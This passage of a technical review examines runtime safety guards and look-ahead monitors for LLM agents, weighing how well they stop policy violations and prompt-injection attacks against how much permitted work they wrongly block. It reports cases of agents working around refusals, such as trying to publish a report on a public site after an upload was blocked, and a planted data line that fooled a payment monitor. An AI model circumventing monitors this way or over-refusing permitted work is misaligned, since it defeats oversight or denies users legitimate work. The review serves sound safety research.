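The predictor also has to be good. With weaker predictors, the agent completed between 19% and 24% of the OS-Harm tasks, about the same as without a guard. Some of these models often flagged reasonable exploration as a serious risk. Even with a good predictor, SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per task and increased the time from 79 to 233 seconds.

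*SafeMCP* (2026) modifies this design by combining look-ahead with a filter on the tools available to the agent. The filter is similar to a shield that can list the safe actions before the agent chooses one.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains the forecast and the judgement together. The model first summarises the predicted continuation of a session, then labels the session as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. During training, half of the reward for a summary depends on how well it matches the actual continuation, and half on whether it leads to the right label. The training data are 75,180 partial sessions that language models simulated and labelled.

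Across four benchmarks, the guard reduced the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe outcomes from 39.7% to 7.1%. Xiong and colleagues report results on harmless tasks for only one of the four, AgentDojo, where the agent completed 68% of these tasks with or without the guard.

They also tested whether the forecasts matter on three of the benchmarks. A version trained without forecasting let through 14.9% of the unsafe outcomes instead of 7.2%, and its completion of harmless tasks fell to 52.6%. When the judging step received a summary of the true future, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 7.2% to 5.2%. So forecasts seem to help this model, and perfect ones would help a little more.

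Accuracy alone was a poor training target. When summaries were rewarded only for matching the real continuation, the guard let through 14.5% of the unsafe outcomes and the agent completed 35.1% of the harmless tasks. Presumably, a summary can get most of the future right and still omit the detail the judgement depends on.

### Sampling the agent's next steps

TRAC, the monitor that rewrites temporal rules after each step, has an extension that looks ahead by sampling. The agent's model generates the next k steps n times from the current history h, and TRAC checks each continuation against the rules:

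risk(h) ≈ (number of continuations that break a rule within k steps) / n.

Alamdari and colleagues set the horizon k to three steps. Suppose the support agent has just opened a complaint, and four out of ten sampled continuations read a record and then send a message. The estimated risk is 40%. If that is above the threshold, TRAC intervenes before the agent takes its next step. The paper does not state the threshold used in the experiments, which tested three interventions:

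- Resampling generates five candidate outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Re-prompting adds the rest of the rule to the agent's instructions in ordinary language. After o, this would be "you must still send an outside message".
- Substitution takes the next action from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules and none to do the task.

Sampling partly makes up for TRAC's lack of a satisfiability check. If a sampled continuation goes from o, r to m, the simulation reaches the forbidden step and TRAC counts the violation. But if the agent reads the record and then never writes to the customer, TRAC still counts the continuation as harmless, because the message is still pending after three steps.

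Small samples also miss rare events. If the agent breaks a rule in 5% of continuations, ten samples will contain no violation about 60% of the time. Drawing more samples takes a lot of computation, because even with ten continuations of three steps each, the model must generate 30 extra steps before every real one. And the sampled steps receive no new input from the environment, so a violation that depends on a tool's unexpected result will probably not show up.

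Alamdari and colleagues tested the system in three text-based environments, in which agents deliver packages by truck, cook a meal or mix paints. They ran each method 40 times. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions lowered the rate of violations, and the agents' task rewards did not fall significantly. This is a fairly weak result, because a company has to choose an intervention before it knows which one will work for its agent.

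The rules for mixing paints contain a dead end much like the support agent's. An agent that opens a door must go through it on the next step, and it must not enter the bedroom, the workshop or the greenhouse. No rule forbids opening the bedroom door, but an agent that opens it can't then follow both rules. A horizon of three steps is enough to detect this, because every continuation that starts by opening that door breaks a rule on the next step. The support agent's dead end can be harder to detect by sampling, because many steps may separate r from m.

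Another advantage of this design is that a program does the judging. Alamdari and colleagues asked language models whether one event in a log came after another, with 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models started making mistakes when the gap reached about ten steps and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this simple rule well but showed the same decline on a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. A guard that has a language model apply the rules, as SafePred does, may therefore misjudge a long session even if its forecast is right.

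The program still depends on a language model to recognise events, such as a message answering a complaint. In a separate test, models recognised events with 98% to 99% accuracy in the paint environment, but only 77% to 79% in the truck environment.

### Scoring a partial session

A classifier skips both the description and the simulation. TRACES (Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks the state of a session and estimates how its risk develops. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested TRACES against their own classifier.

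DreamGuard uses numerical forecasts instead of SafePred's written ones. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers, which a small recurrent network uses to update a fixed-size memory. The network then predicts what this memory will look like after the proposed action. DreamGuard computes two scores from that prediction, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up.

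To train the second score, Lin and colleagues labelled the first hazardous step in each unsafe session. That step gets a target of 1, and a step d steps before it gets

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

up to a maximum distance. If ρ is 2, the targets for the three steps before the hazard are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, counting backwards. Every step in a safe session gets 0. When the same early step occurs in both kinds of session, the network can only learn an average, so the score reflects how often such a step led to trouble in the training data. In this respect it resembles the estimates of a Markov chain, but it can draw on far more detail.

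DreamGuard sets its threshold using safe sessions. It takes the highest score each session reached and sorts these scores. With 99 safe sessions and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score.

Lin and colleagues trained both classifiers on runs from SafetyDrift and then used them on three other benchmarks too. They also tested SafePred. Each cell gives the share of unsafe runs that the guard caught, followed by the share of safe runs with a false alarm:

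| Guard | SafetyDrift | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | ASSE-Security | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | 37.0% / 44.4% | 33.5% / 5.1% | 37.5% / 1.2% | 14.7% / 30.8% | 7.3 to 19.4 |
| TRACES | 96.3% / 33.3% | 35.0% / 20.0% | 16.2% / 21.8% | 72.8% / 36.1% | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| DreamGuard | 96.3% / 3.7% | 76.9% / 29.4% | 74.2% / 13.6% | 77.2% / 9.8% | 0.02 to 0.03 |

TRACES does well on the kind of runs it was trained on but badly on some others. On Agent Security Bench, it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. DreamGuard generalizes better, but its false-alarm rate is eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, so a threshold set on one kind of session can't be trusted on another. DreamGuard's developers produced these numbers, and other testers might get better results from the competing guards.

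SafetyDrift is also an easy benchmark for a classifier because the kind of task predicts most of its violations, as the previous section showed, and a network that reads the task can learn this. DreamGuard has probably learned more than this, since it raised fewer false alarms than a rule based on the kind of task would, although the comparison uses two different sets of test runs.

An early-warning rate means little without the false-alarm rate. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 34.8% of unsafe runs. A version without the recurrent network did so in 61.7%, but it also raised the alarm in 73.7% of safe runs, so its higher rate does not by itself show better foresight.

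### Do agents use the forecasts?

Most of these tests measure a guard as a whole, so a good result may not be due to the forecast. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the intermediate steps. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. When the check blocked an action, the agent received the forecast and had to propose a different action. The same language model served as agent and predictor.

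One of the two environments, HarnessAudit, consists of office workflows with limits on tools, files and the flow of information. Safety adherence is a score from 0 to 100 that falls with each breach of these limits, and task completion is a similar score that gives credit for partial work:

| Model | Adherence: no forecast | Adherence: optional | Adherence: enforced | Completion: no forecast | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
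|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Enforced forecasts raised adherence for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, so the paper's title is slightly more negative than this result warrants. But completion fell for three of the four. GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, gained 5.78 points of adherence and lost 4.66 points of completion.

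Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and other models as predictors, running a new baseline without forecasts each time. The three baselines for this agent range from 76.8 to 78.8, so a difference of one or two points means little. Enforcement raised adherence by only 2.7 and 3.7 points with the other predictors, compared with 8.3 when the agent's own model made the forecasts.

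The other environment, IS-Bench, has household tasks such as cleaning a fan, which the agent should switch off first. Here enforcement helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash, whose share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. For the other three models, this share fell by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points.

Enforcement used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without forecasts in the office workflows and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks. Blocking an action uses more tokens than the forecast alone, because the agent has to read the feedback and propose a new action, which then needs its own forecast.

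When forecasts were optional, agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of the office workflows and in at most 16% of the household tasks. In the office workflows, they changed their next action after about 90% of forecasts, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. In some sessions, the agent had already prepared an action and treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without further checks.

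### Forecasts several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded session and a proposed action, and asked whether a particular step would be risky. That step was either the proposed action itself or a later one, up to five steps ahead in the office workflows and up to two in the household tasks.

For several models, recall (the share of risky steps that the model identified) dropped sharply after the first step, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. This can happen because most steps are safe. If 10 out of 100 steps are risky and a model labels every step safe, its accuracy is 90% and its recall is zero. A company that chose its predictor by accuracy could end up with one that misses most risky steps.

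Generating the intermediate steps one by one did not reliably help. With Qwen3.5-27B and the full rules, this method had higher accuracy at the sixth step than a direct forecast but lower recall, which somewhat supports SafePred's decision to avoid step-by-step generation. The recall of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, stayed comparatively stable with direct forecasts.

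The test is stricter than an enforcer needs. It scores predictions for one exact step, so a prediction of a violation at the fourth step gets no credit if the violation comes at the fifth. An enforcer only needs to predict whether a violation will occur at some point, or whether it has become unavoidable. Each recorded session is also just one way the agent might have continued, so some of the decline with distance reflects variation in what the agent might do, which no predictor can remove.

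### A guard with its verdicts reversed

To find out whether agents use what the forecasts say, Zhao and colleagues tampered with them. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the office workflows:

| Feedback to the agent | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| no forecasts | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| normal forecasts, enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
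| verdict and explanation reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

With its verdicts reversed, the guard blocks actions that the model classifies as safe and allows those it classifies as risky. Surprisingly, adherence rises, because most proposed actions are safe and the guard now blocks them. The agent gets almost nothing done, so it has few opportunities to break a rule. A guard that refused every action would presumably achieve even higher adherence.

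A high safety score is therefore no evidence of foresight, since a guard can get one by keeping tasks from being completed. The completion score reveals this problem in the reversed guard, as would a single measure that counts only tasks completed without a violation.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the guard's explanation with irrelevant text, they kept its original yes-or-no verdict, so the guard could still block actions based on the content of the forecast. The result therefore doesn't show that safety gains are independent of that content, as they suggest. It suggests instead that the explanation matters less for safety than for completing tasks. Without it, the agent is told that it may not proceed but not what to do instead, and completion falls by 10.5 points.

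In the sandbox condition, the guard runs the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checks the outcome. This gives it about the best information it could have on that one step, yet the sandbox worked no better than the forecasts. A sandbox that runs only the next step would also miss the support agent's dead end, because reading the record breaks no rule by itself.

### Why the results disagree

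On WASP, SafePred raised the share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules from 51.2% to 96.4%. A reversed guard could not have produced this gain, because obstructing the agent would have lowered the share. The evidence for JANUS is less complete. Its largest improvement is on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long plans, where unsafe outcomes fell from 84.2% to 7.5%. Xiong and colleagues report no completion rate for that benchmark, so the guard may have achieved some of this by stopping harmless work. At one training setting, JANUS let through 3.4% of unsafe outcomes on average, but completion of harmless tasks on AgentDojo fell from 68% to 46.4%.

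How a guard affects task completion probably depends a good deal on the type of danger. A hidden instruction on a web page can divert the agent from its task, so a guard that makes the agent ignore it improves both safety and completion. In HarnessAudit's office workflows, the agent often needs the same files and tools that it could misuse, so a guard that makes it more careful with them can easily make it less useful.

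Chen and colleagues also used an older agent, GPT-4o, which had a lot of room for improvement, and paired it with a different model as predictor. Zhao and colleagues mostly used the same model as agent and predictor. A model that overlooks a danger when it chooses an action may well overlook it again when it forecasts the result. But using a different predictor is not enough by itself, since the two alternatives that Zhao and colleagues tried with Qwen3.5-27B brought smaller gains. SafePred's revised plans and its rule against unproductive actions may have contributed as much as its choice of predictor.

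The studies also differ in training. Zhao and colleagues instructed general-purpose models to make forecasts and take them into account, while Xiong and colleagues trained their model to write forecasts that lead to correct judgements. When Xiong and colleagues trained forecasting and judgement separately, the average rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 7.2% to 25.4%. This fits the finding that agents with untrained forecasts often react to a warning without becoming safer. Trained guards might do better in the office workflows too, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any.

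## How much permitted work does early refusal stop?

Counting the permitted work that an enforcer stops requires a definition of a wrong refusal. A refusal is wrong by the logical standard if any permitted completion existed after the refused step, and wrong by the behavioural standard if this particular agent would have ended the session within the policy.

The support agent in the earlier example reads a confidential record (r) before it answers a complaint (o) in nine sessions out of ten. An enforcer that refuses every o is wrong every time by the logical standard, because the agent could always have sent its message (m) first, but it is wrong in only one session out of ten by the behavioural standard.

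A refusal that passes the logical standard also passes the behavioural one, because if no permitted completion exists, no agent can choose one. An exact test for bad prefixes passes both if the policy and the list of tools are right. A forecast usually fails the logical standard, because it is meant to stop agents that could still recover but probably won't. The behavioural standard is a fairer test of a forecast, but the result holds for only one agent. If the company keeps the same rules but switches to a model that answers complaints first, refusing o goes from mostly right to mostly wrong.

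### Refused sessions have no ending

The behavioural standard is hard to apply because no one can observe how a refused session would have ended. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also occurs in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors' judgement affects which outcomes can be observed. For uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened.

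A company with a software agent can often estimate how much permitted work early refusal would stop. It logs the enforcer's verdicts without enforcing them, so that every session runs to its end. Among the sessions that ended within the policy, it then counts those in which the enforcer would have refused something. Violations also run to their end, so this is best done in a test environment or with rules whose violation would do little harm. The log doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

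Another option is to restore the session to just before the refused step and let the agent continue several times. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) does this to decide which of a model's errors are worth correcting in training. Half the branches continue from the error and the other half undo it first, all with the same remaining budget of steps and text. An error counts as recoverable if at least half of the continuing branches succeed. It counts as irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter of the continuing branches succeed and at least half of the branches that undo the error do. All other errors are "ambiguous". A teacher model runs the branches, so the result shows what a capable agent could have done from that point, which is somewhere between the two standards.

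Replays can mislabel outcomes in ways that are easy to miss. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports a test on τ²-bench that cut off each branch after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark gives a score of zero to any session that doesn't end by itself, so every branch counted as a failure unless the agent ended the session by handing the customer to a human. Controllers trained on these labels chose the handover in all 6,771 of their decisions. *ExpGuard* (2026), which also replays tasks from a saved point, avoids this mistake by never treating an unobserved outcome as negative.

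### Rare violations and long sessions

Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions will end in a violation, and a predictor catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It correctly stops 95 sessions and wrongly stops 990, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. That share would still be about 91% if it caught the other five violations. Half of its refusals would be correct if it wrongly flagged just under 1% of harmless sessions instead of 10%.

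An enforcer that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly refuses 1% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it will refuse at least one step in about 39% of harmless 50-step sessions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In practice the mistakes probably cluster, because an agent that does something unusual but harmless tends to do it again. Fewer sessions would then be affected, but each of those would have more refusals.

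Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a widely used system. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a language model checks any action that could do real damage. A quick filter checks each of these actions first, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews those the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If the mistakes were independent, a harmless session with 50 checked actions would have a 99% chance of at least one wrong block with the filter alone, and an 18% chance with both stages. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%.

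When Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks an action, Claude usually has to retry once and can then continue the session. It receives the reason for the block and looks for another way, and a person takes over only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Counting refusals therefore overstates how much permitted work is lost if the agent recovers well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a refusal. Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, reports that its own automatic review interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of the chats that use it. Neither company says how many of these interventions were mistakes.

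### When is a refusal worth it?

Whether 990 wrong refusals are too many depends on the value of the permitted work lost to them and the damage the 95 violations would have done. Let p be the chance that the session ends in a violation if the enforcer allows the step, B the value of the permitted work lost to a refusal, and L the extra damage from waiting instead of refusing now.

- Refusing loses B, but only if the session would have complied, so the expected loss is (1 − p) · B.
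- Waiting costs L, but only if the session is headed for a violation, so the expected loss is p · L.

Refusing is better when p · L is greater than (1 − p) · B, which means

**p > B / (B + L).**

L is only the damage that waiting adds. If the enforcer can still block the forbidden step later, L is just the extra cleanup. With B = 10 and L = 2, the enforcer should refuse only if p is above 10/12, or about 83%. If it can't block the violation later, for example because the agent will be unable to meet an obligation, L includes the whole violation. With B = 10 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. A forecast that justifies refusal in the second case can therefore be far too weak in the first. After a bad prefix, p is 1, so the enforcer should refuse if waiting does any damage.

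In the example with 10,000 sessions, only about 9% of the flagged sessions would have ended in a violation. Stopping all the flagged sessions is worthwhile only if L is more than about ten times B.

Companies that monitor business processes face the same choice. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, add two quantities: the cost C of intervening at all, such as an employee's time, and the effectiveness e, the share of the damage that the intervention prevents. Their cost table implies that intervening is worthwhile when

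p > (B + C) / (B + e · L).

With C = 0 and e = 1, this reduces to the simple rule. If an intervention prevents only half the damage, the 1% threshold in the example rises to about 2%. Interventions are often less effective the later they come. One of their cases is a Dutch unemployment benefits office, where staff can seldom recover money already paid to people who weren't entitled to it.

With an agent, e is hard to know because the agent may work around a refusal. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed for technical reasons, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt. A refusal could lead to the same kind of workaround, and an enforcer that refused the first action but missed the second would make things worse.

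### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A refusal can also derail an agent that was doing well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicts whether the agent will fail at the task. The method would also work for policy violations. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

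Given one failing run and one successful run, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. Yet on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions lowered the success rate of the MiniMax-M2.1 agent from 64% to 38%. With the same setup, the GLM-4.7 agent stayed at 70.3%.

Let p now be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

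p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). This has the same form as the rule for refusals, with d in place of B and r in place of L.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these numbers on about 50 tasks before switching an intervention on. In their pilot with simulated household tasks, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps when the agent fails more than 82% of the time, so it should have helped slightly here. On the full set of 202 tasks, it raised the success rate by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the method. A pilot of this size can reveal a disaster like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it is too small to estimate d, the share of successes ruined, well when successes are this rare.

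Forecast errors also cause problems, especially when the threshold is low. Even after a standard correction, the critic's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. A critic with errors that large can't distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, so it is of little use at a threshold of 1%. It would work better at a threshold of 83%, though it would still be far from precise.

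### False alarms without any forecasting

Exact rules can also block permitted work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests five rules that depend only on past events. Each requires the user's approval before one kind of action: deleting something, turning off a protection, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

The study ran no agents. It took recorded sessions from public benchmarks and passed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules. Since the monitor blocked nothing, the recordings show how every session ended. The main source was AgentDojo, whose tasks come in a harmless version and in versions where an attacker has planted instructions. For GPT-4o, the rules flagged these shares of the runs:

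| AgentDojo domain | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| all | 70.1% | 29.3% |

There were only 123 harmless runs, so the overall rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. The rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that each look innocent. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure over-blocking.

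Most of these false alarms come from missing data. An AgentDojo session contains only one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve anything later. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore becomes "no payment", and the monitor flags nearly every banking task. All the flagged runs violate the rules as written, and they count as false alarms only because the user had asked for the payment. An enforcer that applies the rules exactly can therefore still stop three harmless sessions out of ten.

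A narrower rule flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the customer's account data. This reduced the flagged harmless banking runs from 11 of 25 to 6, but it also lowered the share of successful attacks that the payment rule caught from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for e-mails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 7 of 46 to 5. These samples are small, but across all the models in the benchmark, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless banking runs.

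This information also has to be trustworthy. At first, the monitor accepted any line formatted like an account entry, so one planted line made the attacker look like a known payee in 94% of the banking attacks that the rule had flagged. The revised monitor counted a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. After that change, none of the planted lines worked, and the number of false alarms stayed the same.

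Approvals are easy to record when the user takes part in the session. In τ-bench, simulated customers take part, and 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded sessions contain an approval before the agent changes anything. The same rules would presumably raise fewer false alarms on τ-bench. Even on AgentDojo, the 29.3% figure may overstate how much work an enforcer would prevent, because an agent that could ask for approval after a refusal might get it and finish the task.

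### The rule, the forecast and the interruption

Changing only the rule while keeping the agent's proposals fixed shows how much over-blocking comes from the rule. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* for agents that manage computer infrastructure. An agent might read that a file is unused and propose to delete it, but meanwhile another program changes the file's record. The change may be harmless, such as a new audit date, or it may make the deletion unsafe.

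They compared three guards on a real database, with 1,600 harmless changes for each:

| The guard refuses the action if | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Actions completed safely, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| this record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| a fact that makes the action safe no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

No guard let an unsafe action through in these tests, so the difference in over-blocking is due entirely to the rule. But the most precise guard uses only the facts that someone has listed. It missed all five hazards its list did not cover, while the two cruder guards caught three of them. Some over-blocking therefore protects against dangers that the rule's author didn't think of.

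Vasudev and colleagues tested interventions guided by a critic's forecasts. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Most of the loss seems to come from interrupting the agent at all, rather than from choosing the wrong moments. Worst-case enforcers also over-block, but because they ignore how rare the bad case is. None of these studies separates the effects of the rule, the forecast and the interruption in a single enforcer, so how much each usually contributes to the loss is unknown.

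### Ways to lose less work

The best-supported remedy is to refuse a step only until a stated condition holds, as with reading a record while a complaint is open. The most precise guard in the database test works this way, and safely completed about twice as many actions as the guard that refuses after any change to the record.

Naming the failed condition also makes agents less likely to repeat a refused action, though most of the improvement comes from showing them the current record and saying that a condition has failed. Zheng and colleagues blocked small open-weight models in cases where no retry was safe. The models tried again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the record had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy. This fell to 26.6% when they saw the current record, to 5.2% when the notice also said that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition.

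Exceptions and safe alternatives do not eliminate over-blocking. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, derived 15 rules for a coding agent from its past failures, with exceptions where needed and a safe alternative to each forbidden action. The agent receives the rules as instructions, and no program enforces them. The share of runs with improper actions fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. With the rules, at least 38% of runs had no improper actions but still did not succeed, compared with at most 31% before. Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main remaining problem.

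Waiting for another observation helps when the forecast is unstable. Using records of loan applications and traffic fines, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested an alarm that goes off only if the predicted risk stays above the threshold for several events in a row. This reduced the total cost by 20% or more in some settings but made no difference in most. Vasudev and colleagues found that nearly all the damage from intervening on language-model agents came from the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give the right answer. An enforcer can wait while the support agent searches a help page, but it has to decide whether to refuse before the agent reads a confidential record.

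The evidence on warnings is mixed. With ProbGuard, warning the agent lost less work per unsafe run avoided than stopping it did. But in all six comparisons on HotPotQA, warning the agent led to fewer correct answers than undoing its last action. A warning presumably works better if it is specific and true, but the critic only warned the agent that it was likely to fail.

Asking a person instead of refusing saves permitted work, but it may stop few violations. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

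People may pay more attention to a declared plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests for single actions. This doesn't show that they notice more dangers in plans, because they may just dislike an approach. There is also little evidence that plans save permitted work by themselves. Verifying the plans barely changed Soteria's success rates.

Making steps reversible reduces L, which raises the threshold for refusing. If the company can undo a step and lose only 2 on the clean-up instead of 1,000, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 1% to 83%, and the enforcer can allow many more uncertain steps. Anthropic applies this idea when it lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check, because the user can review the changes later through version control. No study compares how much permitted work an enforcer stops with and without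 an undo function. Such a function could restore a deleted file or cancel a queued payment, but it could not reverse the effect of a message that a customer has already read.
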